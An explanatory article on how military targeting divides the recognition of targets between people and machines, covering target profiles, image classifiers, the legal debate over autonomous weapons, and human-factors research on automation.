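# Human recognition and automated response in military targeting

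## What it means to recognise a target

To recognise a target, in military usage, is to work out what something is and whether one may attack it. A soldier on guard who sees a figure coming up the track at dusk looks for a uniform, a rifle, raised hands or a bandage before deciding whether to fire. A weapon can attack without any such search. A landmine explodes when enough weight presses on it, and a more elaborate weapon strikes when a heat shape, a radar track or a camera image comes close enough to a stored pattern. Both weapons match a reading to a general description instead of judging the particular person, and someone can fit that description while being legally protected from attack.

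Armed forces already use several kinds of weapon that strike on a sensor reading. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025 by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, lists mines, certain loitering munitions (which circle over an area until they find something to hit), and the rapid-fire systems that protect ships and vehicles against incoming missiles. The ICRC is a party to the debate, since it wants a treaty banning such weapons where they target people, but it describes their current use as fairly limited. Except for mines, armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and nearly always with an operator watching who can intervene. The ICRC is worried about a drift away from those conditions, towards more kinds of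 target in more kinds of place.

### The engagement sequence

Military targeting has seven steps, from the first sign of a possible target to the aftermath of an attack: detect, track, classify, identify, decide, fire and assess. Soldiers often call this sequence the kill chain. The possible target might be a vehicle on a road at night, some way behind the front.

Detection shows only that something stands out from its surroundings. Lookouts and patrols once did this work, but radar, sonar and heat cameras took over much of it long ago. At this stage, nobody knows whether a bright patch on a heat camera's image is a lorry, a cow or warm tarmac. Tracking adds information about movement, for example that the patch is a single object heading east at forty kilometres an hour. Observers tracked an object by keeping binoculars on it, and radar crews did so by plotting successive echoes.

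Classification assigns an object to a general class, such as lorries, from features like its wheels and size. Observers learned to do this from silhouettes and photographs, and a good observer could do it quickly. Identification establishes the object's owner or exact type, for example that it is a particular army's ammunition lorry rather than one's own or a farmer's. Closer observation often can't settle this, because both sides may drive the same model. Crews have therefore relied on painted markings, transponders that answer a coded radio challenge, maps of friendly units' positions, and reports from people nearby.

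Deciding whether to attack requires more knowledge than any of this. Someone has to know whether the lorry is carrying shells or wounded men, who is standing next to it, what the attack is meant to achieve and whether waiting ten minutes would make things clearer. Traditionally a commander, or in close fighting the soldier with the rifle, judged this from orders, the rules of engagement (the instructions on when troops may use force) and whatever they could see. Firing adds no knowledge about the target, and the target can change in the time it takes. The last step is to assess whether the weapon hit, what it hit and who else was there. Pilots, forward observers and interpreters of aerial photographs did this work, and wrong identifications often first come to light at this stage.

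For planned attacks, the sequence comes at the end of a much longer process. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes targeting as a six-phase cycle, drawing on NATO doctrine, targeting courses and exercises, and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. Political leaders approve broad sets of targets before the cycle starts. The commander turns their guidance into military objectives and tasks. Staff then analyse, vet, validate, nominate and rank individual targets to produce a prioritised list, and only then match each target to a weapon or another means of affecting it. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of the work.

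A soldier on guard perceives, judges and fires in one act, but in other cases several people share the work of recognising a target. A pilot who releases a bomb at a set of coordinates may recognise nothing and rely on colleagues who studied the site earlier. A fair comparison between people and machines has to start from this division of work, in which the person who fires trusts others for much of the recognition.

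### Four senses of recognition

The word "recognition" covers four different achievements, and arguments about automated weapons often go wrong by sliding between them.

- **Noticing** that something is there is a matter of signal against background.
- **Classing** it, as a vehicle say, depends on shape, heat or movement, which sensors can measure.
- **Identifying** it as that army's vehicle depends partly on measurable things such as markings and partly on knowing who is where.
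- **Judging its status**, or status recognition, means deciding whether one may lawfully attack it now.

The evidence for status may lie entirely outside the image. A unit may have agreed an hour earlier, by radio, to surrender. Troops may have taken over a school bus, or given it back.

Machines have advanced furthest at noticing and classifying objects. Software now finds equipment in battlefield imagery and tracks its movement on a scale that no team of analysts could match. Recognising a target also requires judgement, though for some targets very little. An incoming missile is what lawyers call a military objective by nature, so once a system has classified it correctly, hardly anything remains to judge. But a lorry can be a civilian object one day and a military one the next, depending on its use. The ICRC argues that such cases depend on contextual cues that a general description of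 a target captures poorly, and that people are harder still to judge because their protection can change in the moments before a strike.

The judgement of status serves the rule of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and combatants gain protection once they are hors de combat, or out of the fight because of wounds, unconsciousness, capture or surrender.

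An attacker who has correctly determined a target's status must still avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes.

### Autonomous weapons, decision support and teaming

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after a person activates it. It can be simple and need not use artificial intelligence. It is autonomous because it applies force when its sensor readings match a target profile, the set of readings that the system treats as a target. The user therefore does not choose the specific person or object it strikes, and will probably not know exactly when or where the strike will happen.

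People still exercise judgement in this arrangement, but earlier and in more general terms. On the ICRC's reading, commanders must be satisfied when they activate the weapon that every strike it might make will be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active. Unlike a soldier who waits to see the target and judges that one case, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge all the cases that could arise without having seen any of them.

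States have been moving towards a shared definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems. The *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft from the United Nations expert group on these weapons (the GGE on LAWS), describes a combination of weapons and technical components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The group agreed a final version in September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The chair also distinguished a group of targets that the attacking personnel have determined, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system finds its own. A weapon that selects its own targets within a class still meets the definition.

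When officers send munitions against a tank column that their scouts have found, they have recognised a target. If they send the same munitions into a valley with the instruction "tanks", they have only described a type of target, and the weapon determines which objects it strikes.

Autonomy in other functions does not make a weapon autonomous in this sense. A drone can fly itself to a destination, or hold its aim on a target a person has picked, and still fall outside the definition. The magazine Outlook India gives two cases from the war in Ukraine that illustrate the boundary. The first is an interceptor drone described by Ukraine's defence ministry, whose operator selects the incoming aircraft and orders the engagement, after which the drone guides itself to the collision. In the second, a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians.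 A *New York Times* investigation reported that operators directed the drone towards the station and that onboard software then picked the precise object to hit, apparently the propane tanks. The finding comes from Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and examiners of the wreckage, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it. If it is right, software chose the aim point at a site people had selected, and neither "remote-controlled" nor "autonomous" describes that very well.

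A decision-support system finds, ranks or proposes targets and leaves the approval to a person. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, states that a system that detects a target, works out its type and presents the result to an operator who can decide whether to engage is not autonomous as such. The ICRC leaves such tools out of its paper for the same reason. The legal category is clear enough, but it depends on a person's approval, and that person may do much of the work of recognising the target or almost none.

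Human-machine teaming means arranging people and machines so that each does part of one task and the two adjust to each other. The phrase is misleading for remote operation because it suggests two colleagues looking at the same scene. Puscas points out that a remote operator's sensory connection with the machine runs through an interface. The operator can therefore recognise only what the system's sensors pick up and its designers chose to display.

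### In, on and out of the loop

The human role is usually described in terms of a loop. A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot attack without that person's approval, on the loop if the person watches and can stop an attack, and out of the loop if nobody can intervene in time. The terms began in engineering. A 1965 review for NASA sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without, and officials later carried the phrase into defence policy, as the US Army lawyer DiNapoli recounts in *The End of the Loop* (2026). The three labels are not agreed legal categories, and armed forces can apply them rather freely.

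Whether a human is in the loop depends on which process is meant. DiNapoli gives the example of a car with adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. Some writers define the process so broadly that a human is always in the loop, because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine. They have a point about responsibility, since designers and testers shape what a weapon does long before anyone switches it on, but a term that applies to every possible weapon can't be used to distinguish safe arrangements from reckless ones.

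A more serious problem is that the labels describe a person's position but not what the person knows. C-RAM is a US Army system that detects, tracks and shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. A human operator certifies the target in the very short time before the gun fires, and this nominally puts the operator in the loop. But the operator has not seen the shell and has only the system's indication that one is coming. A former operator quoted by DiNapoli describes the job as pressing the button that authorises the weapon to do the rest. The operator approves the strike without recognising anything, and some critics would call this arrangement out of the loop altogether.

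It matters little if an operator doesn't see an incoming mortar round before approving fire against it, because a mortar round has no civilian status to overlook. If the same operator has the same few seconds to approve a strike on a man in a courtyard, their role in the loop is described the same way, but they need to know far more. Asking what the approving person could perceive, how long they had, and whether they could realistically have refused therefore tells us more than asking where they stood in relation to the loop.

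### Three pressures

Too little time, no radio link, and too many targets all discourage designers from protecting the human step, even if judging a target's status is the hard part and people are the ones who can do it.

A shell or missile may arrive before anyone can think about it, and the practice of responding at machine speed has spread beyond air defence. In 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said he no longer thought it possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. Jamming can also remove human judgement by cutting the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Resistance to jamming does not require an autonomous weapon, because a drone can navigate by itself while a person still approves the target. But once the link is permanently lost, no one can be consulted. Ekelhof found that autonomous technologies were entering targeting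 first through the intelligence branches, where analysts preparing attacks had massively more material to process and commanders wanted faster decisions from it.

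## How a sensor reading takes the place of recognition

If no person looks at the target before an attack, the weapon fires when its sensor readings match its target profile. Moyes (2019), in *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy in weapons*, calls such profiles a technical necessity for any system that finds and strikes targets by itself. Moyes wrote the paper for Article 36, a British group that promotes public scrutiny of weapons.

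A diagram in Moyes's *Target profiles* (2019) divides the process into a sensor, an analysis and an application of force, with no human involvement. The sensor measures a physical property. The ICRC lists heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound and electromagnetic signals. A fuze or a computer then tests the measurement against the target profile, for instance by checking whether a weight exceeds a set level or a heat shape resembles a stored one. If the reading matches the profile, the weapon attacks; otherwise it keeps waiting or searching.

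Designers can combine several conditions in a target profile. A profile for a type of armoured vehicle might require a certain length, a hot engine at one end and a speed within a certain range. Each added condition rules out some things that would otherwise set the weapon off by mistake, but also some real targets, such as a tank parked long enough to cool. No profile can include the condition "enemy" or "in military use", because no sensor measures either.

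The ICRC names four points in this process where an attack can go wrong: the profile may fail to describe military objectives, the sensor may be inaccurate, the software or fuze may perform badly, and the strike may miss. If the profile is badly chosen, better cameras and aim only help the weapon hit the wrong things more accurately.

### Four generations of profile

Very different weapons work in this way. The table compares four of them, from the simplest test to the most elaborate.

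| Weapon | Input | Test | Response | Typical false match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure-fuzed landmine | Weight on the fuze | Is the weight above a set level? | Explodes | A farmer or a child |
| Naval mine or sensor-fuzed munition | A ship's sound or magnetism; a vehicle's heat or shape | Does the signature resemble a stored one? | Explodes, or fires at the object | A merchant ship; a civilian lorry with a hot engine |
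| Anti-radar loitering munition | Radar transmissions | Does the signal match a library of hostile radars? | Dives onto the transmitter | A decoy, or the same model of radar in other hands |
| Weapon with an image classifier | A camera picture | Does the score for a target class exceed the threshold? | Attacks, or offers the object to an operator | A farm vehicle with a similar outline |

The landmine's profile is a single number, the weight needed to set it off. Soldiers weigh about as much as anyone else, so weight is almost no help in distinguishing them from civilians. Mines meant for vehicles have a higher threshold, which spares people on foot but not the passengers of a bus. A mine can also remain active for years after the armies have left. The ICRC observes that armed forces have used mines much less restrictively than other sensor-triggered weapons, with unacceptable humanitarian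 consequences, and that states first restricted anti-personnel mines and later prohibited them.

Some naval mines respond to a ship's signature, which includes its noise and the changes it causes in the surrounding magnetic field and water pressure. Signatures differ between kinds of ship. Sensor-fuzed munitions apply a similar test on land, scanning a patch of ground for the heat or outline of an armoured vehicle. These tests can exclude some unintended targets. The ICRC, for example, considers a merchant ship less likely to trigger a weapon designed around an enemy submarine's sonar signature, shape and direction of travel. But a signature indicates only the kind of vessel or vehicle, not whose it is, since two navies may have bought the same submarine.

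Harpy is a loitering munition that homes in on the transmissions of air-defence radars. The manufacturer's brochure, IAI's *HARPY* (2025), advertises it as "fully autonomous" and claims more than forty years of field experience. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a legal working paper, explains how it works, relying largely on the manufacturer's descriptions. Operators programme an area for the munition to circle. It detects transmissions there, compares each one with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and, if it finds a match, dives onto the source without anyone confirming the attack. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the munition automatically breaks off the attack.

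IAI advertises that operators can launch Harpy without knowing where the radar is. With older anti-radar missiles, the crew fires at a radar it has already found. Sari still puts Harpy at the conservative end of the range, because the transmission it tests is the defining feature of its class of target. Identifying an air-defence radar from that signal therefore takes little guesswork.

Harpy can still strike the wrong transmitter, such as a decoy or a radar belonging to another country's forces. There seems to be no publicly documented case of this, though outsiders would have trouble detecting one behind enemy lines. The signal also doesn't show what is next to the radar. Sari points out that nobody can weigh the expected harm to civilians without knowing the actual target's location and immediate surroundings.

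### How an image classifier works

Some loitering munitions already use computer vision to help recognise targets, and a person usually approves the attack (Bode, 2025, *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*).

The classes are a fixed list of labels, such as tank, lorry and bus. To train the classifier, people collect many pictures and label each one correctly. The classifier starts with arbitrary internal settings and produces an answer for every picture. A training procedure measures how far the answers are from the labels, adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. After training, the classifier usually sorts new pictures well if they resemble the ones it was trained on.

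The settings come to reflect whatever patterns in the pictures separate one label from another, without anyone writing down what a tank looks like. These patterns might be turrets and tracks, but if most of the tanks in the pictures stood in snow, snow may also count towards "tank". Sari calls such patterns proxy features because they stand in for the legally relevant features, and argues that they make the final match less direct than Harpy's. The reliability of the match depends on how closely the proxy corresponds to the feature it represents.

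For each picture, the classifier outputs a set of confidence scores, one for each class. If the raw results for a picture are 4.0 for tank, 2.5 for lorry and 1.0 for bus, a common method raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each result, which gives roughly 54.6, 12.2 and 2.7, and then divides each number by their sum, 69.5. The scores are then 0.786 for tank, 0.175 for lorry and 0.039 for bus, which add up to one.

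The threshold is the score an object must reach before the system treats it as a match. The object in this picture counts as a tank at a threshold of 0.75 but not at 0.90. A high threshold makes the weapon miss more real tanks, and a low one produces more false positives. Whoever sets the threshold is choosing between these errors, usually well before the attack.

Because the scores must add up to one, the method produces an answer even for an object that belongs to none of the classes. A combine harvester may score highly as a tank if that is the closest of the three. Bode lists an inability to say "I don't know" among the typical traits of machine outputs, but this is a little too strong for a well-designed system. Engineers can add a class for everything else, or have the system give no answer when the best score is low. These measures work less well on objects that nobody thought to include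 in the tests.

Changing a weapon's permissions can give it more of the choice of target without any change to its recognition software. Sari describes the SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael, which compares its camera's view with learned representations of a type of target. In standard use, the pilot chooses the type and assigns a particular target to each bomb, so the software only has to find an object that a person has already picked. Rafael lets customers set the policy on whether a bomb that cannot find its assigned target may attack another object, and has mentioned automatic selection of a second target as a possible upgrade.

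If a system keeps adjusting its own profile or threshold, people also lose some control over how the target is described. Sari thinks this would blur the line between applying a legal category and redefining it. The ICRC goes further and considers weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature if machine learning can change how they function after an attack starts, because the user can't foresee what they will strike.

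### What a confidence score leaves out

A score of 0.786 means a 79 per cent chance that the object is a tank only if the classifier is calibrated, so that among objects scoring about 0.79, roughly 79 in every hundred really are tanks. Someone has to check this by testing the classifier on realistic pictures. Calibration can fail when the season, the camera or the enemy's camouflage changes, and it also depends on how common tanks are among the vehicles in view. Even a calibrated score does not give the probability that the attack would be lawful.

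Even a perfectly calibrated score would give only the probability that an object belongs to the class "tank", which is not a legal category. The tank might be a war memorial or a captured vehicle that one's own side now drives. The classifier could score either at 0.99 and be right that it is a tank.

Sari argues that the threshold can be treated as a legal safeguard. The law of war requires attackers who are in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian, and it has a similar presumption for objects normally used by civilians. In his view, a weapon that holds its fire below a certain score applies this presumption, and the real issue is whether a reasonable commander would accept the score chosen. This is persuasive when the doubt is about what an object is, but the threshold offers little protection when the doubt is about what people are using it for, because a bus full of troops and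 a bus full of schoolchildren may produce the same score.

States have not agreed on how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Sari finds that the British military manual gives the benefit of the doubt only where doubt is substantial, Norway's requires that a target be more likely lawful than not, and France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty. He thinks the right level of certainty depends on the military advantage at stake and the danger of a mistake. Engineers can build some of that variation into a weapon, but only for circumstances they foresaw and its sensors can measure.

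### The stand-in and the military objective

A profile describes something measurable, so even when the equipment works perfectly, an object can match the profile without being the military objective the commander wants to attack. The ICRC gives the example of an autonomous weapon intended to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Civilians may be fleeing in trucks of the same shape. If the weapon hits one of those, its sensor has measured the truck correctly and its software has correctly matched it to the profile. The mistake was using the truck's shape to indicate military use.

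How serious this is depends on how closely the sensor reading matches the military objective. The match is very close for a warship, much less close for a truck, and less still for a person. In a note on the targeting of people, Article 36 describes outlines, features and gestures as "proxy indicators" that a system uses to represent human beings. According to the note, detecting a firearm would not be enough to make the person holding it a valid target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location. Shepherds and shopkeepers carry guns in some wars. This is one reason both Article 36 and the ICRC want to prohibit profiles that describe people.

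Using a sensor reading in place of recognition also gives the enemy something to imitate or avoid. Troops who know that a weapon responds to a certain heat signature can hide that signature or produce it somewhere else. Decoys fool people too, but a person who becomes suspicious can look for a different kind of evidence, whereas a weapon can only apply the tests its designers gave it.

### What the user still chooses

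The person who activates an autonomous weapon usually chooses the kind of target, the area and the period in which the weapon may attack. For Harpy, the user chooses a library of radars, a place to circle and the time of launch. The munition's endurance limits how long it can search, and Sari cites a figure of two and a half hours. The user doesn't choose which radar the munition will strike, or when.

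The remaining control depends heavily on knowing what else in the area could fit the profile. The ICRC would regard activating a weapon against a type of troop carrier as an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or if the user didn't know what other objects might. The same profile can therefore be acceptable in one place and unlawful in another. A weapon that responds to large moving vehicles poses a very different risk on a road out of a besieged town than in an empty desert.

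Armed forces can also adapt an area to suit the weapon, by fencing it off or moving civilians out. Article 36 calls this a work-around and warns that once an army has declared a zone closed, it may start to expect anyone found there to show that they are not a target. The law instead puts the burden on the attacker. There will also always be people who are too old, too ill or too badly informed to leave.

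How long a weapon stays active matters for a similar reason, because the user's knowledge of the area steadily goes out of date after activation. In the ICRC's interpretation, each attack by an autonomous weapon begins at activation, much as several rules on mines apply from when soldiers lay them. The user has fewer changes to foresee if the weapon is active for a shorter time.

Article 36 (2020) argues that rules should cover every system that matches sensor inputs to a target profile after activation, however simple or advanced its technology. This approach has the advantage of focusing on what the user knows, since a crude fuze and a sophisticated classifier both leave the user unsure which object will trigger the attack.

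### Whether a person has selected the target

For the ICRC, a person who activates an autonomous weapon has decided to use force but has not chosen the target.

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that commanders have long attacked areas and classes of target. Artillery crews shell a wood because they believe it hides enemy guns, and submarine captains have sailed with orders to sink any enemy warship in a stretch of sea. The argument has some force, since orders have often described targets only in general terms. But the submarine captain identified a particular ship before firing, and the gunners knew where and when their shells would land. A commander can launch an autonomous weapon without knowing which object it will strike, or exactly where and when. The closest precedent is the minefield, which does little to support the defenders' argument.

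Attacking an area has never removed the need to consider what is in it. Sari cites the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, in which the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal required civilians to be distinguished from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, case by case. They refused to judge whether attacks were lawful by the character of the zones where they took place.

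Some of the disagreement comes from the word "select". Sari finds no authoritative account of what selecting a target means. If it includes both choosing a category of target and finding an object in that category, people and machines select the target together. If it means only finding the object, the machine selects alone, but that definition leaves out what people did beforehand.

Negotiators at the United Nations have gone back and forth over what counts as selecting a target. Britain maintained in 2018 that Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships, could detect targets within set parameters but could not both detect and select them by its own reasoning. The expert group's draft listed identification separately from selection in August 2024, merged the two in May 2025 and separated them again that December. If "select" meant only the final approval, a state could keep a weapon outside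 the definition by having someone approve without scrutiny whatever the machine proposed. Sari prefers a broad meaning that covers the whole process of narrowing down the possible targets.

Sari and the ICRC disagree about where selection begins. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Sari does not, because mines typically "merely react" to whatever touches or approaches them and don't compare candidates. Harpy, by contrast, searches for objects and compares them with a library. A naval mine that tests a target's signature fits neither description well, since it lies in wait like a landmine but discriminates between targets. The Zaporizhzhia strike would also be hard to classify if software did choose an aim point within a site that people had selected.

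Sari's main argument is about the duty to verify a target, which he divides into four tasks. Someone or something has to gather information, assess its reliability, judge whether the object is legally a military objective, and confirm that this is the object about to be attacked. With the Harpy munition, people make the legal judgement when they approve the class of hostile radars. Harpy then gathers signals, tests how well they match, and fixes on a particular transmitter. But the duty applies to the specific object under attack, and at activation none has been selected, so in Sari's view nobody can complete the verification at that point.

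The ICRC holds that people must make all the legal determinations and must therefore make them before activation. If Sari is right about the duty, the ICRC's position means that no one could ever lawfully use an autonomous weapon. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not. Sari would drop the rule that legal assessments can never be delegated to a machine, and ask instead whether a given machine can do its part of the verification well enough. He cites the lawyer Marco Sassòli, who argues that planners may be far from an attack in time and place as long as they define the parameters and make sure the machine has the information to apply them.

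The ICRC's position is workable if the limits are tight enough for a commander to judge every possible strike in advance, for instance if the weapon can strike only warships in waters without civilian traffic. This is largely why the ICRC proposes limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Sari's division of labour needs much the same limit in practice. People can settle the legal status of "hostile air-defence radars" before launch, so the two sides disagree about radars mostly over how to describe a practice that both would allow. But people can't settle the status of "trucks of this shape" in advance, because it depends on who is using each truck at the time, so a machine that only matches shapes would leave the legal judgement incomplete.

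Sari argues that the law can require a person to take part in verification even when the machine is capable. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, so he concludes that a person must be involved if they could feasibly do some of that work with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal. He also accepts that human checking may take so long that the military advantage disappears, and that a sufficiently capable system could then lawfully do all the verification itself.

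## How the work is divided between people and machines

Sari's test requires a person to take part wherever they could do some of the verification with more confidence than the machine, so applying it requires knowing which parts people do better. Engineers have been comparing the abilities of people and machines since at least 1951, when the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed the strengths of each in a report on air traffic control. They thought people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at reacting quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, calculating and doing several things at once. Designers concluded from the list that they should give each task to whichever does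 it better.

Some of the entries are out of date. Perceiving patterns was considered a human strength in 1951, but software now does much of it. Most such lists still include "judgement" as a human strength, but the term is very broad. It could mean guessing the model of a half-hidden lorry, or deciding whether to attack it when there is a clinic next door.

The rule would have a problem even with an up-to-date list. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) takes up other engineers' criticism that sorting tasks by who does them best ignores how the person and the computer will work together, and how the person will keep up the skill and motivation the job needs. A designer could defend every allocation and still leave the operator with a job nobody can do well.

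### Levels and stages of automation

A second approach measures how much of a task the machine has taken over. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out a ten-level scale for remotely controlled underwater vehicles, which has since been applied to aircraft, factories and weapons. In its usual modern wording, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single recommendation at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts without consulting the person. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports only when asked at level 8, decides for itself whether to report at level 9, and ignores the person altogether at level 10.

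The line between a person in the loop and a person on the loop falls between levels 5 and 6. But the scale mostly describes who makes the final choice, and much of the work of recognising a target comes before that. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting), each of which can be automated to a different degree. In military targeting, detecting and tracking are part of the first stage, while classifying and identifying are part of the second.

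The table rates three kinds of system at each of the four stages. The ratings are rough and describe typical arrangements. Some ratings would differ for another model or operating mode.

| Stage | Close-in defence gun, operator confirming | Piloted drone with target lock | Target-list program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: radar searches and tracks | Low: the pilot steers the camera | High: software combines images, signals and records |
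| Analysing it | High: a computer picks out threats by speed and course | Low: the pilot works out what the picture shows | High: software scores and ranks candidates |
| Deciding | Level 5: the gun fires if the operator approves | Level 1: the pilot chooses the target | Level 3 or 4: software proposes, an officer approves |
| Acting | High: the gun aims and fires | Medium: software holds the aim | Low: other units carry out the attack |

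All three have a human in the loop, because someone must approve each attack. The gun's operator has a few seconds to decide, based on a symbol on a screen. The drone pilot may have watched the target for an hour, though only through a camera, and chosen it from everything else in view. The officer with the target list sees a file that software assembled about a place the officer may never have looked at, and doesn't see the candidates that the software ranked too low to show.

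If the gun's crew switch it to automatic, only the decision entry changes, from level 5 to about level 6. Very little knowledge is lost, because the operator knew hardly anything beyond what the radar supplied. An army could change the target-list program in a similar way by letting attacks proceed unless an officer objected in time. But that officer might have been the only person who knew that the family next door had moved into the building, so the same small step on the scale could have much worse consequences.

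Human-factors researchers have also questioned whether such models describe how operators behave in complex real systems. The stages still help identify where people do the work, but they don't show how hard that work is or whether a machine could do it.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, uses three kinds of behaviour distinguished by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen to assess which tasks automate well. Skill-based behaviour is practised and nearly automatic, like holding an aircraft level. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a learned procedure. In knowledge-based behaviour, no procedure fits, so the person has to reason from an understanding of how things work. Cummings argues that skills automate well if the sensors are good, and that rules do if someone can write them for every situation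 likely to arise. Judgement under uncertainty automates badly because designers cannot say in advance what a good answer would depend on.

On this account, shooting down a missile is a good candidate for automation. Tracking the missile takes skill, and a few rules about speed and direction are enough to make most of the remaining decisions. By contrast, judging whether a man running from a building is fleeing or repositioning takes knowledge of him and of what happened in the last few minutes.

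However, the boundary moves with circumstances. Bainbridge notes that people may do the same work by reflex at one time and by careful thought at another, depending partly on how uncertain their surroundings are. Classing a lorry as a military target could be rule-based in a desert where only one army operates, and knowledge-based a day later when refugees start using the road. If a designer automates the task because it was routine in trials, the machine will also do it after the refugees arrive, when it is no longer routine.

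Cummings developed the argument before the latest generation of software, which now does much work that once looked like knowledge-based reasoning. This weakens the argument as a claim about how well machines can reason, but it holds up better as a claim about missing evidence. However well a program reasons, it can't take account of a surrender agreed by radio if it has no data about the surrender. A person who sees only what the program displays can't either, so assigning the judgement to a human helps only if that person has another source of information or the time to look for one.

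### What automation leaves for people to do

Bainbridge describes designers who regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them. The designers automate what they can, and the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, most of them difficult. The operator also loses the routine work that used to keep them in practice. Bainbridge calls this an irony because the more advanced the system is, the more may depend on the operator's contribution.

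Skills are the first thing to fade when people stop using them. An experienced plant operator can bring a process smoothly to a new setting with very few actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After a long spell of watching an automatic system, the experienced operator may have become a novice. Yet people usually take over because something has gone wrong, which is when they need to be more skilled than average.

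People who suddenly have to take over from an automated system also know little about what has been happening, so they can act only on minimal information. Operators of manually controlled plants would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. For targeting staff, the equivalent would be learning which roads were busy that morning and which unit had just moved. An analyst who opens a file because the software flagged it hasn't had time to do that.

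People are also poor at watching for rare errors. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the employer installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no sound way to tell which of its decisions to reject. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, which leaves them vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

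Bainbridge's evidence comes from factories and cockpits, so applying it to targeting is an inference. Targeting may well be the harder case, because people don't improve at a judgement without learning when they were wrong. A gauge soon shows that a chemical process is badly controlled, but an officer who wrongly approves a strike may never find out.

Some of Bainbridge's remedies would transfer easily to military targeting. She suggests giving operators manual control for a short period in each shift, or simulator practice if that is impractical. She also wants automatic systems to fail obviously. Versions of Fitts's list count it as a human strength that people get worse gradually under strain instead of failing suddenly, but Bainbridge warns against copying this in machines because a gradual decline is hard to notice. An image classifier that keeps giving plausible labels to unfamiliar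 vehicles has this fault.

Another of Bainbridge's recommendations would require a greater sacrifice from an army. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even when that is technically less efficient. When failures develop within seconds, people can't keep up, so the response has to be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says the industrial plant should not be built.

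### Varying the number of checks

A fixed division of work between people and machines will sometimes be wrong if the same task is routine one day and difficult the next. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, written at the US Army War College, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff propose varying the human checks from target to target. They expect a large war to produce thousands of targets a day. Software scanning satellite images could flag thousands of possible targets within a short time, and each would have to wait for an analyst to inspect it.

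The controller takes as inputs the classifier's confidence and the commander's tolerance of risk, which the commander sets with something like a dial. If confidence and tolerance are both low, people verify the output of every step. If both are high, software does everything up to the last step. In between, a person inspects the output only when the classifier's confidence or the estimated danger to friendly forces and civilians fails a strict test. An officer always makes the final decision to attack.

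The controller uses fuzzy logic, which lets a value belong partly to two categories. In Lowrance and colleagues' example, a risk tolerance of 33 out of 100 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 as half moderate and half high. That makes four combinations, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Each combination has a rule that sets the level of checking to minimum (0), moderate (0.5) or maximum (1). If two of the four rules set it to moderate, one to minimum and one to maximum, the weighted average is 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 1) = 0.5. A result below 0.25 means minimum checking and one above 0.75 means maximum checking, so this target gets moderate checking.

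The scheme directs people's limited attention to the cases where the classifier is least sure, which is sensible if the worry is mistaking one vehicle for another. It helps much less with status recognition, because a clear picture of a lorry scores highly whatever the lorry is carrying, and fewer people check pictures with high scores. Lowrance and colleagues suggest that the likelihood of harm to civilians could be another input, which would help if someone knows where the civilians are. The dial poses a different problem, because the commander chooses how much risk to accept and civilians may bear much of it.

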